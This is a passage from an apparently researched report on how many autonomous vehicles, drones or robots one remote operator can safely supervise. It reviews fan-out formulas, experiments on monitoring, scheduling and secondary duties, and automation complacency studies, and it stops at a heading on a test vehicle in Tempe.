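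In the 161-second example, an overlap of 0 gives 11.2 vehicles instead of 12.2. The operator can still be responsible for 12 vehicles, but if each stands still while it gets help, only about 11 are moving at any moment. Planners comparing two fan-out figures should check that both count the same thing, either all the machines a person is responsible for or only those that are working.

To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off, and the most capable planned routes around nearby obstacles. All three types had the same controls, so each interaction should have taken about the same effort. Average activity time rose from 4.36 for the simplest robots to 14.42 for the most capable, and fan-out rose from 1.46 to 5.11. Activity time divided by fan-out stayed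 close to 3 for all three types, as the formula predicts.

This is reasonable support, but Olsen and Wood calculated the effort from the formula instead of timing it, because much of an interaction happens in the operator's head. They also measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion, and their robots never crashed. A person could therefore score well while paying little attention to most of the robots, which would be dangerous with cars. Fan-out also depended on motivation. In earlier tests without races, some people made little effort and reached a low fan-out, but it was much higher after Olsen and Wood offered prizes.

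### Adding the time machines spend waiting

In both formulas, the operator goes to a machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add two kinds of waiting. A machine may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Their formula is

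FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1,

where WT is the total of the queueing time and the time lost to poor situation awareness. The time the operator needs to think about the problem is already part of IT.

If vehicles in the 161-second example wait an average of one minute for each intervention, the formula gives 1,800/221 + 1, or 9.1. The wait reduces the number of vehicles by as many as the passenger calls did. With both waits and calls, a rough estimate is 0.8 × 9.1, or seven whole vehicles. This assumes the calls do not lengthen the waits, but they almost certainly would, which would lower the number further.

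Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each person supervised four simulated drones that attacked air defences and answered a commander's questions. Three people used each of four planning displays, which ranged from a table of text to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Unexpected events forced participants to change the plan 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other.

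Drones waited an average of 263.7 seconds for someone to notice a problem, compared with 35.0 seconds in a queue. Solving a problem took an average of 81.5 seconds once the person had selected the drone. In the busier session, unnoticed problems caused 72% of all delay. When Cummings and Mitchell put their measurements into the formula, including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

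A display that warned people about busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes made some of the waiting worse. In the busier session, people using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help. An additional task inside the control software can therefore distract a supervisor as much as a phone call can.

The percentages are rough. With only three people per display, one inattentive person could change a result considerably. Cummings and Mitchell also treated inactivity as a sign of lost awareness, so they may have counted someone as unaware who had seen a problem and was thinking about it before clicking.

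The formula is also difficult to use for planning a larger fleet. Waiting usually grows with the number of machines, so a planner can't simply use the waiting time measured with four drones in a calculation for 12. The planner would need to know how long machines wait in a fleet of 12 to find out whether 12 is too many. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction, which seems right.

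### Switching between machines

If interaction time is measured in tests with a single machine, it may leave out the time needed to switch between several. Crandall and colleagues estimate interaction time and neglect time from experiments with one robot and a secondary task, which takes much less work than testing teams of every size. They note that a robot's performance can keep falling while the operator works out what it is doing, so the operator has to return before performance drops to the lowest acceptable level.

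Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two steps should take longer with more robots. When they varied the speed of the bouncing robots in a further test, participants kept an average of 4.44 of the slowest robots active but only 1.62 of the fastest, and the effort per interaction was about 39% higher with the slowest. Speed could have affected the effort in other ways, but the result is consistent with effort per interaction increasing with the number of robots. A planner who measures 161 seconds with one vehicle should therefore expect a longer time with 12.

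### Machines that need help at awkward times

The formula also holds only if interventions fit together without gaps or overlaps. Nickerson and Skiena simulated cars that could drive themselves except in certain stretches, such as roundabouts, where an operator had to take over. The cars could not stop, so a computer spaced them out so that no two would need the operator at once. Nickerson and Skiena then compared how long the group took with how long the cars would have taken one after another, and called the result effective fan-out.

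| Share of route that needs an operator | Formula | Cars on different routes | Cars on the same route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Effective fan-out was lower than the formula predicted in every case, even though the computer had exact information about where each car would need help. Sending the cars along the same route lowered it further, because there were fewer ways to keep their difficult stretches from overlapping. Real vehicles are less predictable, and a flooded street or a power cut can leave many of them needing help at the same time.

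Another approach is to simulate the queue. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) does this for remotely driven trucks, with between 0.3 and 1 operator per truck. The simulation allows up to three minutes for an operator to take over a truck, a ten-minute rest after each task and a 45-minute rest after four and a half hours of driving. Fan-out does not account for rest. A simulation can also estimate how long vehicles wait at each staffing level, so an employer could use it to estimate the added wait if operators also had to answer passengers.

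### How long people think a machine can run alone

The vehicle in the example can run by itself for 30 minutes, but its operator has to estimate that time and may get it wrong. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long a robot can run by itself and how long a person thinks it can. The robot's actual ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's validation study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the new model predicted it more accurately.

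An operator can underestimate or overestimate how long a vehicle can run unattended. If the operator checks each vehicle every 10 minutes when it could run for 30, fan-out in the 161-second example falls from 12 vehicles to four, because most of the checks are unnecessary. If the operator leaves it for an hour, it may stop after 30 minutes and stand unattended for another 30. Overestimating is more dangerous, and it may make the operator appear to have time for another duty.

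Remote assistance on request partly avoids this problem, because the operator doesn't have to guess when a vehicle will need help. But a vehicle that doesn't detect its own mistake won't send a request. If the employer expects operators to catch such mistakes, the operators have to keep checking vehicles that seem to be driving well, and the time they spend on those checks should be counted as interaction time.

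### An operator who is never idle

At the formula's limit, the operator has no time to rest, write up a log or look for developing trouble. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. If an employer uses 70% as the limit in the 161-second example, capacity is 0.7 × 12.2, or eight whole vehicles. The passenger calls also count towards the 70%, which leaves 50% for vehicles and reduces capacity to six. That is half the original answer, and the calculation still doesn't include any waiting time.

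The 70% limit is a useful warning, but it is based only on how much of the time a person is busy. A minute spent reading a simple notice counts the same as a minute spent judging whether children are about to cross a road. Busy time would also not show a decline in monitoring like that of the student pilots with two drones.

### Can good scheduling beat the formula?

Some errors make fan-out too low. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each machine can run alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose each vehicle needs 161 seconds of help, and one difficult vehicle can run alone for only 10 minutes while the others can run for 30. The operator can help only three others while the difficult vehicle runs alone, so the largest team that passes has four vehicles.

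An operator could manage ten vehicles by returning to the difficult one after every three others. Three of these rounds take about 32 minutes. In that time, the difficult vehicle gets help three times and never runs alone for more than about eight minutes. Each of the nine others gets help once and runs alone for just under 30 minutes. The operator has no spare time, but every vehicle gets help within its limit.

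Mau and Dolan (2006), in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, developed a scheduling method to minimise the robots' total downtime. In their simulations, it let one person supervise more robots than an earlier method had predicted, especially when some tasks were much longer than others. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as fan-out. Mau's explanation is that robots in realistic teams differ and their needs vary.

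The order in which an operator helps robots can make a large difference to downtime. Suppose one robot needs 20 seconds of help and another needs 300. The operator works for 320 seconds in either order, but the robots return to work after 20 and 320 seconds if the quicker job is done first, and after 300 and 320 seconds if it is done second. Because robots' needs vary, there are also moments when none of them needs help, and the operator can use that time to help extra robots.

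This conflicts less with Cummings and Mitchell's result than it first appears to. Mau's extra robots can get more work done even if some of them have to wait. Waiting is acceptable for robots surveying an empty area, but much less so for a car stopped in a traffic lane with passengers inside. Also, the person in a scheduling simulation simply takes the next task, whereas most of the delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from people not noticing that a task was waiting.

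Good scheduling software could still help real operators by showing them which vehicle to attend to next. But a rule that favours short tasks needs a fair estimate of how long each will take, and it must make exceptions for urgent ones, or several quick lane questions could go ahead of a collision. Phone calls make scheduling harder because the software can't predict how long a call will last, and the operator may be unable to leave it when a more urgent request arrives.

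## How many machines can one person watch or direct?

In experiments with real operators, the number of machines one person could handle has ranged from two to more than 100, partly because researchers have often mixed two jobs. Someone watching machines has to notice which ones are in trouble, while someone directing them also has to decide what each one should do and instruct it. People can generally watch more machines than they can direct, so the limit for one job is a poor guide to the limit for the other.

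### Watching for cars that need help

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell had 24 people watch simulated cars without directing them. Participants watched three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute trials. When a car seemed to need help, they referred it to another, hypothetical operator. The participants were experienced drivers with limited experience of monitoring, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025).

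In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), participants watched forward-facing video from every car on a 50-inch screen. The cars stopped occasionally, for about 20 seconds on average, and most stops were harmless. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop of around 51 seconds, which the researchers had designed to tempt people to step in. Sometimes the car sent a request for help. At other times it stayed put after a traffic light turned green, or stopped for no stated reason. A timer showed how long each car had been stopped, and a short message gave the reason. After ten seconds, the border of the car's video usually turned amber.

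People had the best situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They took an average of 13 seconds to respond. When a car requested help through an on-screen message, they provided it 92% of the time. When a car did not request help, they left it alone 94% of the time, but this figure appears to combine ordinary stops with cars that were stuck, so we can't tell from it how many stuck cars people missed.

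Accounts of the results with nine cars differ. Bogg and Birrell conclude in their abstract that people could manage temporary surges to nine "without significant performance degradation". Coventry University reported that performance stayed steady between five and seven cars but "dropped considerably" at nine. Both could be true if average performance fell but varied too much between people for the drop to be statistically significant. The abstract is probably the better guide to the statistics, but it does not show that nine is safe. Bogg and Birrell chose a sample large enough to detect a small to medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also kept the number of cars fixed within each trial, so nobody faced a sudden increase from five to nine. The experiment supports using five to seven cars for routine staffing.

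With only three cars, people tended to micromanage. They misjudged harmless stops and handed over cars that would soon have moved off by themselves. Researchers at Coventry University suggest the task was not challenging enough. Missing information also played a part. Across all the trials, 54% of needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, and another 22% at traffic lights. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene. Several participants said they could not see the passengers' progress, and one began to suspect a malfunction as time passed. Some asked for video from inside the car, which might prevent many of these interventions at any fleet size.

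The design of the alerts also affected how often people intervened. In each trial, the researchers left out the amber border during one long stop. People then intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help, although the researchers had expected them to miss more cars that did. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the car had detected its own delay. A company that changes its alerts may therefore need to measure again how many cars its staff can watch.

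In every event in this experiment, a car stopped. A car that kept driving when it should have stopped, like the one that passed the school bus in Austin, would not have started the timer or turned the border amber. The range of five to seven cars is therefore evidence about finding stranded cars. A person who also had to spot dangerous driving could probably watch fewer.

### Why watching takes more time than responding

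With nine cars that each needed a decision about every ten minutes, 13-second responses would take up only about 20% of a participant's time in a trial. Fan-out calculated from those responses alone would be 46 cars. People did best with far fewer because they also had to keep checking the other videos and rule out the harmless stops. Counting only responses would make a supervisor of nine cars seem free for most of the hour and able to take on another duty.

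Someone also has to help the cars that the monitor hands over. If seven cars each need help once every ten minutes, and each request takes 72.6 seconds, the average that *Trajectory Guidance* measured for planning a path, a second person would be busy about 85% of the time. The real ratio would then be seven cars to two people. Cars in a commercial service should need help less often, because Bogg and Birrell included frequent problems to keep their participants engaged. But a company that quotes a number of cars per monitor should also count the staff who help those cars.

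### When the number of machines changes

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested the sudden changes that the Coventry experiment lacked. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying in a flock. During each clip one drone vanished, and people had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

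Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but it did affect workload ratings. People who had just watched a smaller flock rated their workload the same as or lower than people who had watched a flock of the same size twice in a row. After a larger flock, they rated it the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adjust gradually, while some of the earlier strain remains after small decreases. However, several participants said they felt relieved when the number dropped, which does not fit the ratings very well.

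Larger changes affected accuracy. People were less accurate when the flock grew by eight drones than when its size stayed the same, and more accurate when it shrank by eight. Their workload ratings no longer differed. Someone who goes from 8 drones to 16 may therefore perform worse than someone who has been watching 16 all along, without reporting a higher workload.

This matters when one supervisor takes over a colleague's vehicles during a break. Hunt and colleagues recommend adding machines gradually and removing them in larger steps. Adding them gradually seems sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The clips were too short to show how long the effect of a change lasts, and Hunt and colleagues describe the results for small changes as modest. They also point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, which leaves people to deal with unfamiliar problems.

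### Watching patients' heart rhythms

Hospital workers known as monitor watchers each watch far more patients than anyone in Coventry watched cars. These technicians or nurses sit at a bank of displays that show the heart rhythms of patients elsewhere. One watcher may have from 16 to 72 patients, depending on the hospital, according to Veeva's clinical trial entry *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*. Hospitals also differ in what other tasks they give watchers.

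Little evidence supported these numbers. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) noted that there were no guidelines or studies on how many patients one person could safely monitor. It reported a randomised laboratory trial in which 42 technicians and nurses from cardiac units each watched between 16 and 48 patients. The researchers timed the participants' responses to a simulated cardiac arrest.

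Watchers can take on so many patients partly because the monitor sounds an alarm when it detects an abnormal rhythm, so they don't have to scan 72 traces for problems the way someone watching video has to look for dangerous driving. The watcher then alerts a nurse by pager, phone or loudspeaker, and the patient gets help only when the nurse arrives. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) simulated abnormal rhythms on working hospital units and found that responses became slower as nurses felt busier, but experience made no difference. The researchers could not fully separate these effects from other events on the units, but the result suggests that hospitals need to consider how busy the nurses are when setting a limit for watchers. Likewise, a limit for someone who monitors cars and hands them to another operator needs to take into account how busy that operator is.

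### Watching 15 drones but directing three

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) concluded that one operator could supervise up to 15 military drones but control only up to three. Supervising meant checking that each drone was in working order, while controlling meant managing its mission and its equipment, such as the camera. The paper drew on a series of studies with highly experienced operators in a simulated control room.

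In the first version of the task, five men with four to seven years' experience looked after five drones each, far fewer than 15. They could call up the data for only one drone at a time and had to compare 13 readings with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. A full round would take 25 minutes, so a fault that appeared just after a check could go unnoticed for 20 minutes or more.

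Porat and colleagues then redesigned the display. One version marked faults in orange and red, and another showed graphs of how a reading was changing. The limit of 15 depended heavily on the display. The same five men tried the versions at least a month apart, so practice may also have helped, but practice alone probably did not make up for a checklist that took five minutes per drone.

Porat and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Cummings and others, which divides control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission. Stabilising an aircraft takes so much attention that nobody can do it for several at once. Cummings estimated that one person could control four or five vehicles, or supervise up to 12, if automation handled both flight and navigation. These numbers are close to the limits of three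 and 15 that Porat and colleagues found, which suggests that people can supervise roughly three to five times as many drones as they can control.

More automation does not always let one person handle more machines. In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, cited by Porat and colleagues, people performed best when the software proposed an action and waited for their consent. They did worse when they controlled the vehicles manually or when the software acted unless they objected. Cummings and others found that people became overloaded, and the whole system performed worse, when software revised its plans very rapidly, which gave them more plans to check.

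Porat and colleagues compared a single operator who had reached the limit with a team controlling the same number of vehicles. The team usually did better. The single operator did better only when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because team members then had to spend time coordinating. Porat and colleagums also quote John Senders, who argued that the number of vehicles per operator becomes irrelevant if a team works as one flexible system. Waymo's pool of agents is a partial example, because the company needs enough agents for the whole fleet and does not assign each one a fixed set of cars.

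### Guiding up to four cars through roadworks

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), twenty-three people with no experience of remote control guided between one and four simulated cars through motorway roadworks. All the requests arrived at once, and people had 120 seconds to resolve them. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, so the operator only had to plan the route. An operator could see up to two of the cars but direct only one at a time.

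The table shows how hard people found the work and how far the cars strayed from the middle of the lane. The second measure adjusts for the distance each car travelled, and lower scores are better.

| Requests at once | Task load (out of 20) | Lane deviation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

Task load rose most when a second request was added, and lane keeping was reliably worse with two, three or four requests than with one. As the number of requests grew, people missed more of them and cars waited longer for attention. Colley and colleagues conclude that people can handle several requests but perform worse when they do.

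How people gave their instructions affected task load nearly as much as how many cars they had. Average task load was 6.1 when they chose from paths the software suggested, 8.0 when they clicked a series of points, and 9.7 when they drew the path with the mouse. The difference between choosing and drawing was almost as large as that between one request and four.

The number of steps helps to explain this. At the normal zoom level, each car needed at least three choices, seven clicked points or ten drawn paths. With four cars and 120 seconds, an operator who chose paths had to make a choice every ten seconds, while one who drew them had to finish a path every three seconds. With four cars, operators who drew paths missed by far the most requests. A company that wants its staff to handle more vehicles might gain more from better path suggestions than from training.

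Eye tracking also showed that when several requests were open, people spent more than a quarter of their time looking at the second car but hardly looked at the list of requests still waiting. One participant asked for a mode that would switch to the most urgent case after a short warning. This suggestion deserves attention because most of the delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment came from people not noticing a problem.

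The test was in some ways harder than a real service, where requests would rarely all arrive in the same second and trained staff would probably work faster than novices. But it was easier in other ways, because the researchers left out video delay and nobody had to guide cars for more than two minutes at a time. The researchers stopped at four requests because pilot tests had shown that four was already very demanding, although their software could handle seven.

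### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest numbers of machines per person come from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to test robot swarms in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, based on the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, one commander at a time directed between 81 and 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

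The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of orders, such as inspecting the outside of a building. When the commander started part of the plan, each vehicle planned its own route, avoided obstacles and tried to free itself if other vehicles blocked its way. The commander could add new orders and let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. On the busiest day, a plan with just eight orders sent out the first wave of vehicles.

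*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes how one user controlled 174 vehicles with another team's system in the same DARPA programme. It also explains that the effort of commanding each robot individually grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, and can grow faster if they have to coordinate closely. For example, a person who makes two robots push the corners of a box must keep switching between them to keep the box straight. Both teams avoided this by leaving most of the coordination to software, so the commander's effort depended mainly on how many orders to give and how many problems to sort out.

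Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 exceeded the overload threshold, which is about 3%, or roughly half an hour out of 17. Overload occurred on eight of the 12 shifts. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but "just for a few minutes at a time".

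Some periods were much harder than average. On a day when important visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible in action, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

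The next day, network failures kept the vehicles on the ground for much of the shift. The team eventually sent up two drones as a test. The commander usually coped with about 100 vehicles, but this time the commander's workload went above the threshold while they were fixing a fault in the display. An employer who judged spare capacity by the number of machines would have wrongly expected the commander to have plenty at that point.

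The estimates are uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload and used a fixed average from a model of a different task. Their estimate therefore could not rise when the commander had more to look at, even though one of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the workload. The noise meter also failed on every shift, and the researchers had to fill in most of its readings. But some of the estimates may be too high, because stress raises the heart rate and can be mistaken for physical effort. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the estimates.

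The two commanders were also unusually familiar with the system. Both had helped to develop it and used it for three to eight hours a week, and one was able to repair the display during a mission. Other team members helped them by changing batteries, watching for safety hazards and reviving drones disabled by simulated enemies, while the experimenter relayed radio messages. The exercise shows that one expert can give orders to a swarm of this size, but not that one person can look after 100 vehicles alone.

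### Why the limits differ so much

The table compares the main results. Some of the numbers are the most that people managed in a test, while the hospital figures describe existing practice.

| Source | Number per person | What the person did | What others or the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues | 1 to 4 requests at once, with losses from the second | Planned each car's path | Cars controlled speed and avoided collisions |
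| Porat and colleagues, controlling | Up to 3 | Managed missions and equipment | Automation flew the drones |
| Bogg and Birrell | 5 to 7 | Spotted stopped cars that needed help | Cars displayed messages and another operator took over |
| Porat and colleagues, supervising | Up to 15 | Checked that drones were in working order | Displays marked faults |
| Veeva | 16 to 72 patients | Watched heart rhythms | Monitors sounded alarms and nurses went to patients |
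| Adams and colleagues | About 100 | Gave orders to groups | Software coordinated vehicles and staff serviced them |

One person can handle more machines when each machine requires less of their work. At the top of the table, the operator has to work out what every car should do. Further down, the operator only has to find the machine with a problem, and further down still, only has to respond to an alarm. The DARPA commanders often did not deal with individual vehicles. An employer who adds alarms or group orders can expect one person to handle more machines, but only for problems that the alarms detect or the orders can solve.

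How often machines need help and how long each problem takes to solve can change the number one person can handle just as much, as the fan-out formula implies. The Coventry cars each had a problem about every ten minutes. If each problem took 72.6 seconds to solve, one person could keep up with at most eight cars. If each car had a problem only once every two hours, one person could keep up with at most 99.

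*A data-informed analysis of scalable supervision for safety in autonomous vehicle fleets* models cars that need a remote supervisor only when they merge onto a motorway, using traffic data from 1,097 merge points in California. Because each car rarely needs help, one remote supervisor could cover more than 100 cars, and the service would need over 99% fewer supervisors than if each car had one on board. The model is based on traffic and did not test people, and it leaves out the need to notice a car in trouble or recover from a distraction.

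Studies also define failure differently. Adams and colleagues judged the commanders by whether they completed their missions, and a swarm can do that after losing many of its vehicles. On the visitors' day, the commander launched 74 of the 91 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, which counted as a success. A taxi company could not accept stranded passengers the way a swarm commander accepts lost vehicles. In the roadworks experiment, a request failed if the car had not got through within two minutes, which would be a dangerously long delay for a patient whose heart has stopped.

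Robotaxi companies plan for many more vehicles per person than people managed in the car experiments. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, reports that some proposed commercial models have one remote operator for more than 30 vehicles. It describes a widening gap between what is commercially desirable and what may be appropriate. Waymo reports 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, which is about 43 vehicles per agent.

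That ratio does not contradict the limit of five to seven, because Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Whether the agents have time for other tasks depends on how much help the cars need. With all 3,000 cars on the road, the agents would be busy less than 70% of the time only if each car needed less than about a minute of help per hour, or about six ten-second exchanges. Senator Markey's office could not obtain the figures needed to check this.

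## What happens when a supervisor is given other duties as well?

An employer can fill a remote operator's spare time with duties other than supervising more vehicles, such as answering passengers or dispatching shuttles. In the most direct test of this, Schrank and colleagues had 34 people resolve requests from simulated driverless shuttles while doing a memory task that stood in for other duties. On average, people still resolved each kind of request in under a minute, but the harder version of the memory task slowed them down, increased their workload and lowered their ratings of their own situation awareness.

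### Resolving requests while remembering digits

German law requires supervisors of driverless vehicles to have a technical qualification, so Schrank and colleagues recruited only people with a degree or a state technician's certificate in fields such as mechanical or electrical engineering. The participants were 23 to 31 years old, 30 were men, and 62% had experience monitoring technical systems such as aircraft or pumps.

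Their training was short. They explored the workstation by themselves for 5 to 10 minutes, and then the experimenter guided them through three requests: the puddle, the blocked lane, and a closed road for which the operator had to choose a new route. Participants also practised the n-back task, comparing each digit with the previous one (1-back) or the one before that (2-back).

In the main trials, each person resolved each request once with no memory task, once with the 1-back and once with the 2-back. The digits began 25 seconds before the request arrived and continued until the person had made 30 comparisons. The researchers told participants to put the requests first, but also warned them that neglecting the digits would disable the vehicle. The table shows results averaged over the three requests.

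| | No memory task | 1-back | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to resolve it | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Correct digit comparisons (out of 30) | – | 29.7 | 28.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

People took about seven seconds (17%) longer to resolve a request with the 2-back than with the 1-back. Differences in how long they took to accept a request could be due to chance.

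People resolved requests slightly faster with the 1-back than with no memory task. This difference could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone resolved the three requests without digits first and so had more experience by the time the memory task began. That practice may have hidden some of the second task's effect on performance. The comparison between the 1-back and the 2-back is more reliable because the researchers varied which came first.

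People probably did worse on the digits during requests than their overall scores suggest. Thirty comparisons took 150 seconds, but with the 2-back, people spent only about 54 seconds accepting and resolving a request, so only about 11 of the 30 digits came during that time. People made an average of 1.7 mistakes per trial. If they made all of them during the request, they got about one in six of those 11 digits wrong.

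### What "sufficient" awareness meant

Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants achieved sufficient situation awareness even with the memory task, because average ratings were above the middle of the scale in every condition. The lowest average was 5.9, on a scale from −5 to 13 with a midpoint of 4. But there is no particular reason the midpoint should match how much an operator needs to understand before sending a shuttle into the oncoming lane.

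Situation awareness ratings on the SART questionnaire were 1.65 points lower when people did the 2-back memory task than when they had no memory task. Schrank and colleagues report only the total SART score, so it is unclear whether people understood less; the whole fall could have come from higher demand on their attention.

The researchers measured only speed, the digits and people's ratings, though a count of wrong decisions would have been more informative. The puddle was also harmless every time, so someone who gave clearance without studying the video would have finished quickly and done nothing wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether a second task makes mistakes like the one with the school bus in Austin more likely.

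The workload ratings are easier to interpret. They rose by more than half from no memory task to the 2-back, where they were still just below the middle of the scale. Schrank and colleagues point out that the requests were simple and that people had just practised them. They expect more interference when the work is complex or unfamiliar, which their experiment did not test.

They recommend keeping operators' duties closely tied to assisting vehicles, and suggest giving passenger communication to someone else. They are more open to extra vehicles, and cautiously conclude that one operator might assist several if that person never had to deal with two at once. The passenger recommendation is a sensible precaution, but the measured delay is a weak argument for it, because seven more seconds matter little to a shuttle that has already stopped safely. The case for a separate passenger role depends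 more on how real calls would affect an operator's judgement, and the experiment did not include any.

### How digits differ from a phone call or a second vehicle

The memory task was in some ways less demanding than real duties. People heard the digits and answered aloud, so they could keep their eyes on the shuttle's video. Schrank and colleagues argue that the interference they measured is therefore a lower limit, because a second task that also needed the eyes would interfere more. Supervising a second vehicle would also add a risk of confusion that the digits did not, because its requests would look much like the first vehicle's. An operator might confuse the two streets or give an instruction to the wrong vehicle.

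A phone call uses hearing and speech, as the digits did, but the operator has to work out what the caller wants, decide what to do about it and perhaps remember to call back. The call may also be about the same problem as the request. A passenger who reports smoke gives the operator useful information, whereas the digits were unrelated to the road.

In other ways, the memory task was harder than a call. A new digit arrived every five seconds, and people could not pause the task. An operator on the phone can often say "one moment" and look at the screen, and a log entry is even easier to put aside. The lower limit that Schrank and colleagues suggest may be right for a second urgent request, but too high for duties that operators can safely postpone.

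Researchers would need to replace the digits with real duties to find out which of these differences matters most. Schrank and colleagues suggest having operators help passengers over an intercom. Comparing calls that operators may interrupt with calls that they must finish would also be useful, because an employer can adopt either rule without buying new equipment.

### Taking over a truck after reading

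A second task that takes the operator's eyes off the vehicle can cause longer delays. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) describes a study of remote drivers responsible for a 40-tonne truck in north-east England. The truck could drive itself, but the drivers sometimes had to intervene from a workstation. Before intervening, they had been monitoring the truck in one condition and doing a distracting reading task in another.

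After reading, people supervising trucks took an average of 5.3 seconds longer to react. They also took 4.2 seconds longer to make what the researchers call critical strategic decisions, such as whether the truck should go. In the shuttle experiment, by contrast, the memory task did not make people slower to accept requests. One likely reason is that people can listen to digits while watching for a notice, but they can't read while watching a truck.

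Remote driving is a harder case than remote assistance because the driver has to get ready to use the controls as well as understand the scene. A driver who has misjudged the truck's speed or position may also have to correct the mistake while the truck is moving, whereas an assistant can usually take a few more seconds to look again.

At 30 kilometres per hour, a truck covers about 35 metres in 4.2 seconds and 44 metres in 5.3. A delay that long could easily cause a collision if the truck needed help while moving, but the danger is smaller if the truck first stops by itself. Newcastle University notes that vehicles at this level of automation can start fail-safe procedures automatically. An employer who wants remote drivers to do other work therefore needs to know how reliably the vehicle stops by itself before it needs their help.

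An employer can't remove the risk just by telling staff to drop other work when a vehicle needs them. The remote drivers in the study did not have to keep reading while they dealt with the truck, but they were still slower because they had been reading beforehand and had to find out what was happening. Phil Blythe, who co-wrote the study, expects one remote driver to oversee several trucks. A driver who had been busy with one truck might need a similar amount of time to understand what was happening with another, although the reading task did not test this directly.

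### Missing failures while busy with other tasks

In both studies, people knew that a vehicle needed them. A supervisor who has to notice failures without being alerted faces the further problem of automation complacency, the tendency to check automation too little because it usually works.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. People missed failures of an automated system when they also had other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference.

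Trust in the automation therefore does not fully explain why people miss failures. People who trust a system can still notice when it goes wrong if they have nothing else to look at. But when another task needs attention, they have to decide where to look, and it is easy to neglect a system that has worked for the past hour. Each check that finds nothing wrong also makes the next one seem less necessary. A manager who tests staff on monitoring alone would miss this effect and might conclude that the staff have plenty of attention to spare.

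One objection is that automation fails far more often in such experiments than in practice. A participant who sees several failures in an hour may learn a way of checking that would make little sense for equipment that works for months. Frequent failures also remind people to watch, so an experiment could underestimate how much a busy supervisor would miss. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman responded with an experiment in which failures were rare, and people with other tasks still did worse.

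Even failures that are rare in a laboratory are more frequent than many failures on the road. Reproducing a failure that a supervisor meets once in several years would take an enormous number of test sessions. Accident investigations can show what happens when failures are that rare, but not how often people in the same position avoid an accident.

### The test vehicle in Tempe

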